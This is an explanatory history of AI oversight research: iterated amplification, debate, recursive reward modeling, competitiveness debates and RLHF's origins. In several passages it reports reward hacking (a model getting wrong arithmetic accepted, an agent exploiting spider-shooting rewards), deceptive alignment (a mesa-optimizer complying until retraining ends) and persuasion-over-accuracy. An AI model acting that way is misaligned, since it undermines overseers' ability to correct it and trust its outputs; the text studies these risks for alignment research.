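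Safety researchers have kept the idea. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it amplified oversight, in which developers systematically reduce a question too hard to supervise to questions they think they can supervise. The human's role has become less certain, however. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) notes that splitting tasks by hand is hard to scale to complex tasks, and suggests that reasoning models could learn to split them.

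Others have used the loop to make models more capable. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced language models trained with "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", which the company calls both an alignment strategy and a path to superintelligence. Amplification here means extra computation, such as longer reasoning or several attempts at an answer, and the model then learns to produce the improved result directly. No person splits the question or combines the answers, so the method lacks the part that was supposed to carry human goals. Deep Cogito's evidence consists of benchmark scores against rival models, which don't measure whether the models stayed aligned. Ord considers this kind of loop a plausible form of recursive self-improvement that could bring transformative AI sooner, though he warns that it might quickly plateau.

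Much of the recent work on decomposition also brings back the outside check that Christiano's version omitted. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for subquestions that help another model reach a known answer. *D-CORE* (2026) trains a model on its own decompositions, but reference solutions matter most for getting good ones.

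*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model when to hand parts of a task to fresh copies of itself. On 50 difficult web-research questions with known answers, its success rate was 40%, compared with 24% for a model trained to work alone, but it took 18 times as long on the questions that both could answer. The model keeps delegating after training, whereas iterated amplification teaches a model to work without help from copies. When the model received a bonus for each subtask completed, it launched large numbers of easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate eventually collapsed. Rewarding the share of subtasks that succeeded avoided this.

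Training without correct answers is possible but fragile. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles, with a fixed copy of the same model as the judge. Their paper, *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, cites iterated amplification as related work. With three of the four sets of judge instructions they tried, the model learned to get wrong solutions accepted. Only the most explicit instructions worked about as well as a formal checker. The researchers could detect the wrong solutions because a program can check arithmetic.

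Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, come closer to what the 2018 proposal needed. Their model invents its own subtasks, which have no answer key, and writes a scoring guide for each one before a copy of itself begins work. Training rewards guides that rank successful attempts above failed ones, with success determined by a program or an outside AI judge. On a set of text-based coordination tasks, this raised the success rate to 65%, from 52% with Gandhi's method. On a set of crafting tasks, adding a reward for guides that spread the scores apart, whether or not better work scored higher, cut the success rate from 75% to 66%. A program can still verify the final result of all these tasks. Lyu and colleagues leave for future work the case where even the final result has no exact check, which iterated amplification was meant to solve.

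## 2018: debate and recursive reward modeling promise safety without loss of strength

Geoffrey Irving, then a researcher at OpenAI, feared that splitting questions into pieces, as iterated amplification does, would be too inefficient to compete with unsafe ways of training AI. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he described another idea he had considered. One model would answer a question, another would explain the answer, another would explain the explanation, and so on with no clear end, which felt to him like "ridiculous epicycles". Then AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, became very strong at Go by searching through moves and countermoves. Irving saw that if each model looked for flaws in the previous model's output, the explanations would become a game with a winner and a loser, the kind of game machine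 learning had just proved very good at.

This game became the method called debate. Later in 2018, researchers at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling, which uses helpers instead of an opponent. Both proposals aim to train AI on tasks that people can't judge alone, without making the AI weaker.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI debaters see a question and each gives an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the debaters can be two copies of one model that trains by playing against itself. A reward model can replace the person as judge in most debates.

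Suppose the council asks which school should get a heat pump first. Alice answers Elm Street, which has the oldest boiler, and Bob answers Hill Road, which burns the most gas. Alice points out that Hill Road's electricity supply is too weak for a heat pump. Bob shows a letter from the grid company promising an upgrade in March. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. She can't switch to a third school, because that would concede that her first answer was wrong.

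The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. The full case for Hill Road might include hundreds of points and counterpoints, but strong debaters go straight to the one most likely to decide the debate. The same applies to long documents. In the interview, Irving imagined a 300-page book with one malicious argument buried in the middle. The opponent could win by pointing to that passage. After training, developers can use a model's opening answer without running the debate, since training favors answers that would survive an opponent's objections.

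All this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. They tried it informally with human debaters, who could see a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about it to a judge who couldn't. Each debater could reveal one pixel, and the honest debater usually won. In their example, the honest debater describes a spot as the cat's green eye, and the liar replies that it is a blade of grass. But a lie has to fit the rest of the picture, and the honest debater points out that grass would also be green above or below that spot.

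Irving and colleagues hope that, if the claim is true, both debaters will be honest at equilibrium, the point where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They also hope that training can get close to this equilibrium and that debaters there will be "approximately as strong as unrestricted AI", meaning AI trained with no safety measures.

### What a judge gains from each extra move

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that answers yes or no in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H therefore can't search through every possible solution to a large problem, but the debaters have unlimited computing power.

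| What H has to work with | Formula | Problems it can settle | Similar form of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question *q* alone | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| A proposed solution *x* | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| A solution *x* and the best reply *y* | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-move debate |
| Many alternating moves | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Long debate |

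The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". With direct judging, H has to work out the answer itself. With one witness, a model finds a solution and H only checks it. A bus route that visits each of a thousand schools exactly once may be very hard to find but is easy to check. In a two-move debate, Alice has to find a plan that survives every objection Bob could raise. If the number of moves can grow with the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

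Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how H can settle a question without doing most of the computation. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. At each move she must divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Bob disputes |
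|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

H checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but if a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob can always trace the error to a single number. If Alice had said six, she could have divided her count truthfully every time, and Bob could not have won. H only has to add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end. Each move halves the range, so a dispute about a million numbers takes about twenty moves.

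Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, because real debaters have limited computing power and real judges make mistakes. But they conclude that, at least in theory, only the models and the training, not the supervision, could limit performance. They therefore hope that debate could solve alignment "without sacrificing model strength".

In theory, debate could go beyond the hope about equilibrium, which is for parity between debaters and unrestricted AI. In the table, reinforcement learning from a judge's verdicts reaches only NP, while debate with the same judge reaches PSPACE. Achieving this in practice would be an advance, because it would allow systems to be trained on questions whose answers no judge could check directly.

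### Why the network stays unrestricted

Debate changes how developers score a model but not how they build it. Irving and colleagues emphasized this because they "want safe approaches to be competitive with unsafe alternatives". Their precedent was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, which was trained using a tree of moves but had a general type of network with no such tree built into it. Likewise, developers could train any network to debate, including one invented later, so they wouldn't have to choose between debate and a better design.

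This freedom also creates a safety risk. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving said that a model might learn so much about the world while becoming a good debater that it developed goals of its own. The judge sees what the model says but not its reasons for saying it. Irving wanted to add interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, so that one debater could point to a malicious thought behind the other's argument.

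Debate could still be less competitive than other training methods. A model may need more capacity to argue for an answer than to know it, and Irving and colleagues accept that aligned systems would then be weaker and developers less likely to use them. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post announcing the proposal, adds that debaters use more computation than models trained to answer directly. A rival could also train an AI in a simulated world with little connection to human goals, where it might practice much faster than people can judge debates.

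Irving and colleagues give several reasons to hope that debate will add little overhead. Developers often train an extra network to help the main one learn, then discard it, so needing an opponent during training is not unusual. Arguing against oneself is also a good way to think, and a strong enough model might learn to do it anyway. If so, debate would teach a generally useful skill, and some of the extra training counted as safety overhead would improve the model's capabilities.

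Their last reason is that people may not want answers that nobody can explain, even from a stronger system, and could wait for debate to catch up if the delay was acceptable. This is a case for tolerating a less competitive method. Every developer would have to wait, which is the coordination problem that Christiano's competitiveness requirement was meant to avoid.

### Debating with pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak for real debates, so Irving and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognize a digit from four or six non-black pixels chosen at random. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge rated as more likely.

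| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins when the liar can change digits | Honest wins when the liar must commit to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar had to name a digit before the first pixel was revealed. Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if any of the nine lies succeeded. Even so, having to commit to one lie seriously handicapped the liar. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. This may be because the players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player couldn't show the dark gap that would rule out an 8.

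The result supports the central claim within this game. A player trying to deceive the judge chose half the pixels, and the judge still did far better than with random pixels. But the liar could only choose which pixels to show, not fake them. The experiment also compared debate with random evidence rather than with evidence from a single honest adviser, so it doesn't show how much the opponent contributed.

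The debate experiment provides almost no evidence about training. The debaters were a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge freely, and no model learned anything by debating. The debaters also knew more than the judge but weren't any better at reasoning, because the researchers used hidden information as a stand-in for superhuman ability. The experiment therefore didn't test whether debate can teach a model something new or whether debaters end up as strong as unrestricted AI.

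*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) generalizes the pixel game. In its model, debaters take turns revealing true facts to a judge, who reasons correctly about each fact but ignores that the debaters selected them. If each debater gets at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, the truth wins, because an honest debater can reveal everything. If they get even one turn fewer, the judge can end up completely wrong.

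Suppose a heat pump will work at Elm Street only if ten conditions hold, and all ten do. The judge initially gives each condition a 50% chance. With five turns, the honest debater can prove five of them, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge then puts the chance that the other five all hold at (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. On other questions, a dishonest debater can stall by raising unlikely problems that each take at least one turn to dismiss, or the judge's belief may keep swinging until the last fact is revealed.

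Irving's full game can avoid the first difficulty because the honest debater can claim that all ten conditions hold, and the opponent then has to name one that fails. Kovařík and Carey regard such high-level claims as critical to debate's success but leave them out of their model. They also suggest swapping the debaters' speaking order as a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth.

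Debate helps only if the judge is good enough. Irving and colleagues assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Irving said in the interview that if a model had to reach human level before it could judge well, developers would have to align the judge before using it to align the debaters.

### Helpers instead of an opponent

In recursive reward modeling, Leike and colleagues keep the reward model but add agents that help the person judge better. Developers first train an agent on a task the person can evaluate alone. That agent then helps the person evaluate a second agent on a harder task, and the second agent can help evaluate a third.

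For the heat-pump report, the lower level might be a helper that takes one sentence and the page it cites, and marks the passage that supports or contradicts the sentence. A council officer can rate this work by reading one page. The upper level is the agent that writes the report. The officer can't check 200 citations, but can check the dozen the helper flagged and then rate the whole report. These ratings train the reward model for the report writer.

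With more helpers, the same arrangement could handle more complex work. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike describes an agent that designs computer chips too complicated for even an expert to understand. The expert knows what matters in a chip, so one helper could report on its speed and another on how hot it gets. A single model would learn to predict the joint verdict of the expert and the helpers, and the chip-designing agent would train on those predictions.

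Leike and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification, but the person only has to evaluate results, not show how to reach them. The list of things to evaluate must be complete. If no helper checks for noise, the report writer may learn to recommend cheap heat pumps that are too loud for lessons. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for omissions. They leave open whether a lower helper's mistakes would cause larger ones higher up or whether training could correct them.

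### The demand that safety cost nothing

Leike and colleagues want a solution to be "economical", one of three properties they look for. Training aligned agents "should not face drawbacks in cost and performance" compared with other approaches, because such drawbacks would give people a reason to build unaligned ones. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) later named these two requirements training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. As written, Leike and colleagues' standard is stricter than Christiano's, which allows an extra cost as long as its share shrinks toward zero, but it is also vaguer because it includes no measure of success.

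The design is meant to save work in three ways. People don't have to rate everything the agent does. They also don't have to work out which early action led to a good result, because reinforcement learning does this. And when someone invents a more capable agent, developers can plug it in and keep the reward model, so progress in ordinary AI research makes the aligned system stronger too.

Leike and colleagues also judge rival methods by whether they can stay competitive. They think imitating people is unlikely to do so in the long run. Agents that care only about immediate reward have less reason to make harmful long-term plans, but needing a person to reward each useful step limits their performance. Training a model to copy an expert's reasoning, as in the version of amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, is meant to make the model easier to interpret and trust, but it may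 not be economically competitive either. Leike and colleagues consider their own method more promising than these alternatives.

### When evaluating is no easier than producing

Recursive reward modeling works only if, for many tasks, evaluating the outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. "Easier" can mean taking less labor or fewer insights. Leike and colleagues find some support in the common belief that P and NP are different, which would mean that some solutions are much easier to check than to find. They also point to peer review, where researchers routinely assess papers they might not have been able to write.

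Leike and colleagues offer a yes-or-no question as a counterexample to their own assumption. If the officer asks whether a heat pump will keep Elm Street warm in January and the agent answers "yes", the officer has to work out the answer to know whether it is right, so evaluating it is no easier than producing it. They reply that the assumption holds again if the officer also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce.

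This reply is weaker than it looks, because an explanation helps only if the judge can tell a sound one from one that is merely convincing. Wen and colleagues later trained models to argue for their answers, and the models became more persuasive but barely more accurate. A helper might make it possible for the judge to tell the difference, but then someone has to be able to evaluate the helper. This chain of evaluation must end in something a person can judge directly, and Leike told the Future of Life Institute that some subjects, perhaps including moral philosophy, may offer nothing like that.

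At the end of 2019, Leike still described the recursive part of recursive reward modeling as "basically only in the idea stage". A good test needed a task too hard for people to evaluate unaided but easy enough for the AI systems of the time, and few tasks met both conditions. He considered having an amateur judge chess with the help of agents that colored the squares under threat. But he thought this would teach researchers little that simpler experiments couldn't, and since AI could already play chess, it wouldn't add a new ability. The demonstration Leike wanted would therefore have advanced capabilities as well as testing a safety method.

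### Which parts developers could remove

Some parts of each design are clearly for performance or clearly for safety. The unrestricted network in debate and the replaceable agent in recursive reward modeling are for performance. With weaker ones, the oversight might work just as well, but the system would lose to unaligned rivals. Debate's limit on the length of statements is partly for safety, because Irving and colleagues think a long message might manipulate a person into doing something dangerous but doubt that one short sentence could. Leike and colleagues suggest that a person could approve an agent's plan before it is carried out. A developer who cared only about performance could drop both precautions.

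Whether such a developer could also drop the human judge depends on the task. In Go, the rules determine the winner, and Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, which plays at a superhuman level without any human verdicts, as debate with the rules in place of the judge. No rule determines which school to convert first, so the judge's verdict supplies both the goal and the training signal. A heating company might still replace the council's verdict with its own sales figures. Training with the opponent or the helpers could then make the system better at selling heat pumps, and neither design would prevent this.

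The opponent in debate and the helpers in recursive reward modeling are the hardest parts to remove. An opponent exposes lies and also gets harder to beat as the model improves, which Irving and colleagues consider an advantage for training. Helpers catch errors that would otherwise earn a reward, so the agent learns to avoid those errors. Without an opponent or helpers, developers training a model for a hard task must rely on unaided human approval, which can make the model both less safe and less capable.

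Continued human feedback serves capabilities as well as safety. Leike told the Future of Life Institute about an agent playing the video game *Hero*, which awards points for shooting spiders. When people stopped giving feedback during training, the agent learned to stand next to a spider, start shooting and turn away. The reward model counted this as a hit, so the agent kept doing it without killing the spider. With more feedback, the reward model could learn not to reward this, and the agent would have to aim at the spider to earn reward.

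## 2019 and 2020: doubts that the proposed methods could compete

Debate and recursive reward modeling let developers use any network they like, so aligning a system never requires an inferior design. In the December 2019 AI Alignment Forum post *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who also wrote for AI Impacts, argued that this freedom was not enough. A network's abilities also depend on its training data and objective, and a safety scheme usually changes both. "Prosaic" alignment relies on today's kind of machine learning instead of waiting for a deeper theory of intelligence.

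### Before or after the ordinary training

Kokotajlo conjectures that the most capable AI will come from the best algorithms working toward the best objectives, on the best data or in the best simulated environments, and that a system lacking any of these will fall far behind. If so, developers who want to use debate have two choices.

They can train a new network from scratch to win debates before human judges. The network may have the best design available, but it lacks the training that makes rival systems intelligent. That training is a huge and varied collection of video games for Kokotajlo's imagined rival, and would be most of the text on the internet for a language model. Kokotajlo doubts that a network trained only on debates could argue about complex topics at all, and he expects it to be much worse at finding the truth about them.

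Or they can build the most capable system by ordinary means and then retrain it to debate. This keeps the abilities, but the system may have already become a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that pursues an objective of its own. If such a model understood that retraining was meant to change its goals, it could behave as its trainers wanted until the retraining ended. Kokotajlo concluded that competitive safety schemes "must deliberately create misaligned mesa-optimizers" and then find a way to align them.

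The choice also affects where a system's capability comes from. When developers retrain a finished system, most of its ability comes from ordinary training, and the safety scheme mainly redirects it. A scheme used from the start has to teach the system everything, so if it succeeded, it would itself be a way of building powerful AI. If Kokotajlo's conjecture is right, nobody will build very capable systems that way, and debate and amplification will be finishing steps for systems that other methods have made capable. They can still teach those systems something new, but only on tasks where the earlier training had no good signal.

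### Replies from Hubinger and Christiano

Hubinger agreed that the concern was real. He said amplification and debate rely on the assumption that language modeling alone can provide everything they need while staying competitive. He thought this was probably true, though researchers seldom stated it. Both methods work through questions, answers and arguments, so they lose little by relying on language if it is rich enough to teach general reasoning. Language would not teach fine motor control, but Hubinger doubted that this would matter for the first highly advanced system, whose main purpose might be to help build the next one.

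Under this defense, AI research is the task on which amplification has to compete. Hubinger wanted such a system to help make its successor safe. A system good enough to do that would probably also be good at making its successor more powerful.

Christiano was skeptical that predicting existing text or copying human demonstrations would be enough, but he didn't think the methods depended on that. He usually imagined joint training, in which an agent and a question-answerer improve together and every update changes both. At each point the question-answerer "knows everything the agent knows." Christiano also saw a problem, unrelated to hidden goals, with adding the question-answerer after training the agent. The question-answerer could not use the patterns the agent had learned from its main objective, so its answers would be less intelligent than the agent's actions and a poor basis for judging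 them.

Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, would have become nearly as good if it had trained to answer questions at the same time. Christiano said this depended on two conditions. First, there has to be a network that can play and answer questions while being only slightly larger than one that just plays. He called this "a key premise for the whole project" and thought it reasonably likely, because the network only has to output information it already has. Second, training has to find that network in only slightly more time, which he thought it probably could.

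Kokotajlo stayed more doubtful because developers can't usually mix in tasks from an unrelated field and expect training to work. Shah agreed about unrelated tasks, although he guessed that even those would slow training less than tenfold. But answering a question about how to counter a particular strategy uses the same concepts as playing well, and Shah noted that adding related tasks often improves performance.

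If Shah was right, the safety component could have a negative alignment tax. But Christiano's argument that the tax would be low depends on asking the question-answerer only for what the agent already knows. That would make the agent's knowledge available to people without adding much to it. Hubinger later analyzed a version in which one model learns to play by reinforcement learning, with few restrictions, while another learns to tell a person everything needed to match the first model's play. Developers then discard the player and keep the explainer. Even if this worked completely, it would mostly transfer an ability that ordinary reinforcement learning had created.

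Experience with language models has since settled part of the argument. After talking to commenters, Kokotajlo had conceded that the dilemma would not arise if training systems to predict text reliably produced non-agents, but he was skeptical that it would. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* has a later comment, evidently Kokotajlo's own, according to which this "seems to probably be true enough in practice". Pretrained models probably don't pursue goals or understand their own situation, and he wrote that some doubt had been warranted, but less than he'd had. Developers could therefore get most of a model's ability from training on text and then train it to fit human judgments, without starting from a hostile agent.

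That comment applies to models that have only learned to predict text. Developers now train these models further, with a great deal of reinforcement learning, to act as agents, and a scheme that starts from one of those agents is open to something closer to Kokotajlo's original worry.

### Late, expensive or weak

A footnote to the dilemma distinguishes two ways a safe method can fail to compete. It is date-competitive but not resource-competitive if people can build safe systems as early as equally powerful unsafe ones, but at a much higher price. It is resource-competitive but not date-competitive if the safe version eventually costs about the same, but for a dangerous period people know how to build only the unsafe one. Kokotajlo worried more about the second case.

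Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, split resources further into cost and performance, and argued that the importance of each kind of competitiveness depends on how AI develops. Suppose a single project could improve its AI so fast that it gained a decisive advantage. A rival system twice as capable at half the price would still lose if it took 100 days longer to build. If AI instead spread through the economy over several decades, the date would hardly matter, while cost and performance would. Kokotajlo rated iterated amplification as decent on date but weaker on cost and performance.

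Christiano preferred to treat cost and performance as one figure, the percentage of overhead, because developers can usually trade one for the other. Kokotajlo replied that the rate of that trade varies. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in a slowly changing economy, but as much as cutting it to a hundredth in a contest between political factions, where the one with the best adviser wins.

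Arriving late can also reduce an advance to parity, if a cruder method trains the same skill first. A high price can't do that.

### Hubinger's two questions

In the 2020 overview, Hubinger assesses the training and the finished system separately. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing the whole lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. This allows more sacrifice than Leike and colleagues did, since a team may give up part of its lead for safety. In a comment under *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Hubinger explained that the distinction is useful for identifying what to fix. A method that falls short on performance needs a stronger objective, and one that falls short on training needs a better training process.

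One form of amplification trains a model to copy the answers of a person working with copies of that model. Hubinger expects this training to be competitive for tasks that mostly involve thinking, such as general decision-making, but not for physical control. A perfectly trained model would imitate an enormous tree of people consulting one another, so performance depends on what such a tree could achieve. The method should perform well if people can always split hard tasks into easier ones, but it will fail if hard tasks need insights that no such tree can reproduce.

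Developers could instead train the model to produce answers that the person and the copies approve of. The model might then perform better by finding ideas that no human would have thought of, but it might also find ideas that only sound good. Hubinger points out that when it takes a long time to discover that an idea is bad, the method may at first look much more competitive than it is. Developers who compare methods early could therefore conclude that the model has become more capable when it has only learned to persuade.

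Hubinger also adds a safety check to the proposal. A person, helped by an earlier version of the model, examines the new version's internal workings for signs of deception. If the new version is too opaque to pass, training stalls. The check may therefore make the proposal uncompetitive even if amplification alone would be competitive.

**Recursive reward modeling** needs people's feedback but no demonstrations, which Hubinger counts as a major advantage in training. It also has to teach one general model many poorly defined tasks, which is harder than teaching it one. On performance, the method can produce ideas that no person would, and it can learn long-term strategies that a model rewarded only for immediate approval wouldn't. Hubinger warns that both strengths are also potential dangers. If the models at different levels have conflicting goals for the final answer, they may compete for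 control over it, making the system less aligned and less useful.

**Debate.** Training by self-play has produced very strong programs for Go, *Dota 2* and *StarCraft*. Those games can be scored automatically, but a debate needs a human verdict, so developers can collect far less training data and the model must learn much more from each debate. A second model that predicts the verdicts would help, though Hubinger expects it to create new safety and competitiveness problems.

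The theoretical case for debate's performance is stronger than the case for recursive reward modeling or approval-based amplification. Hubinger cites a proof that if each side can cross-examine earlier versions of its opponent, arbitrarily strong debaters can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially many steps to check. He credits the other two methods with solving problems in NP, a smaller class. But no real model is arbitrarily strong, and Hubinger thinks the practical difference might be minimal.

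None of these assessments is a measurement, and almost all are conditional. They do show that the three methods could fail for different reasons: amplification because people can't split the task, recursive reward modeling because the helpers' efforts conflict, and debate because human verdicts are scarce.

### How long a safe version would take

In the Alignment Forum discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one reader estimated how much longer OpenAI would need to build an aligned artificial general intelligence by iterated amplification than to build an unaligned one. The estimate assumed that OpenAI had $10 million a year and that the rest of the world did not change. The table gives the reader's probabilities, with a column of invented durations for the case where the unaligned system takes ten years.

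| Time needed for the aligned system | If the unaligned one takes 10 years | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1.1 times as long | 11 years | 3% |
| At most 2 times as long | 20 years | 5% |
| At most 5 times as long | 50 years | 10% |
| At most 10 times as long | 100 years | 30% |
| At most 100 times as long | 1,000 years | 60% |

That leaves a 40% chance that it would take more than a hundred times as long. The reader argued that the best learning method people can find without restrictions is likely to perform much better than the best one they can also trust to be safe. The reader called this a prior and knew of no strong evidence either way. The estimate is best read as one person's pessimistic view in 2019. It assumed a narrow form of amplification, in which the model learns only by supervised learning. Leading developers also now spend vastly more than $10 million a year.

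Christiano was more hopeful. In a 2017 post, he saw "a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%," that the strategy could eventually train benign agents that perform as well as the best agents produced by a standard type of reinforcement learning. In a 2020 comment on Kokotajlo's post, he described the goal as coming within 10% of unaligned systems in cost and performance.

Christiano thought such a small overhead was conceivable because developers might not have to judge everything the model does. Suppose that judging a heat-pump report with several helpers takes three times as much computation as writing it and learning from it. Judging every report would quadruple the total computation, but judging one in thirty would add 10%. This works if the model can learn most of its task without rewards, which Christiano called "a big open question". He told Kokotajlo, who had taken the goal for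 a description of existing systems, that the best implementation at the time would be neither competitive nor aligned in a way that would scale. A permanent overhead of 10% would also fail Christiano's own 2017 test, which required that percentage to shrink toward zero.

The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to. Christiano said "eventually" without setting a deadline, and he relied on learning from rewards, which the reader's narrow definition excluded. Another participant doubted that early research would settle the question. If a safety method makes little progress, the task may be too hard, the approach may be wrong, or researchers may have started too soon, and optimists can keep believing one of the last two explanations.

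The pessimistic reader also predicted that an agent built with amplification and *unrestricted* learning would outperform one built with amplification and safe learning. Developers could then keep amplification to make models more capable and drop safe learning, much as Deep Cogito later adopted the amplification loop without a person to guide it. In that case, the research would have contributed to capabilities even though it was uncompetitive as a safety method.

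### What each outcome would mean for the label

If developers use the whole of a method, there are four possible outcomes, depending on the answers to Hubinger's two questions. One example below is narrow reward modeling, another proposal Hubinger analyzes. In this method, an agent learns a single kind of task from human feedback and stops when a situation looks unfamiliar. The examples assume that the hopes or worries about each method are right.

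| | Affordable to train | Expensive to train |
|---|---|---|
| Performs well | *Recursive reward modeling whose helpers work together.* Developers adopt it for its own sake. It is an advance if no other method can train the same abilities, and parity otherwise. | *Debate that needs a human verdict each time.* Developers adopt it only for tasks that nothing else can train, where it is an advance. |
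| Performs poorly | *Narrow reward modeling.* It adds little capability and suits jobs where caution matters more than range. | *A network trained from scratch on debates alone.* It adds almost no capability, and few developers would use it. |

A method in the bottom row is easy to classify as safety research because it doesn't give anyone a more powerful system. But it protects few people unless governments or companies agree to use it. Kokotajlo noted that even badly uncompetitive schemes could help if activists and lobbyists kept the unsafe systems off the market, though he expected that to be hard as well.

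Debate's place in the top right shows why people worried about faster AI progress could still object to a method with a high training cost. The cost would discourage developers from using debate where they have a cheaper way to train the same skill. They would save it for tasks on which they had no alternative, where it would add the most capability.

An aligned system that performs too poorly to compete in the market might still be useful for alignment research. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike writes that even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch to another model. But an aligned system that does alignment research doesn't have to compete for customers, so it might be worth running even if it needed 10 or 100 times as much computation to match an unaligned one. Such a system would be unlikely to speed up capabilities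 research much, because anyone who wanted AI for that could run the unaligned system with less computation.

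## 2017 to 2023: the dispute over whether RLHF research sped up AI

RLHF was the first alignment method to become standard in commercial AI products, so it was the first real test of whether a competitive alignment method makes AI more powerful. Researchers concerned about safety did much of the early work on it. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and the field began to attract far more money and attention. Two months later, Christiano defended his decision to work on the method. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF had sped up AI a great deal.

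### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught agents to play Atari video games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from these choices as the agent trained. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and most tasks took at most five hours of their time. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a skill nobody knew how to write a reward for. On some tasks, agents trained this way beat agents trained on the real score.

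Christiano and colleagues wanted to expand what reinforcement learning could do and to address concerns that AI systems would pursue the wrong objectives. They followed the same basic approach as research from 2012, and described their contribution as making it work with modern deep learning on much harder tasks. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* starts the history of RLHF in 2008 with TAMER, a system that learned a reward from people's scores for an agent's actions.

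Christiano tried RLHF on language models in 2017, but the prototype wasn't good enough to scale up. Irving then joined OpenAI and built a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. In a follow-up, the team trained models to summarize text, and Christiano thought the result looked ready for production. Some of the team went on to apply RLHF to OpenAI's products.

The outcome was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate and ranked the model's answers for RLHF. In one hand-picked example, someone asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

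People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

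The final training run took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. A company with no interest in safety could have chosen to invest in alignment based on these figures.

RLHF imposed an alignment tax at first, making the model worse at reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in some of the original text-prediction training removed most of the loss, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on a few tests. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low tax because, as Christiano had said in 2017, a high one would encourage people to use unaligned models.

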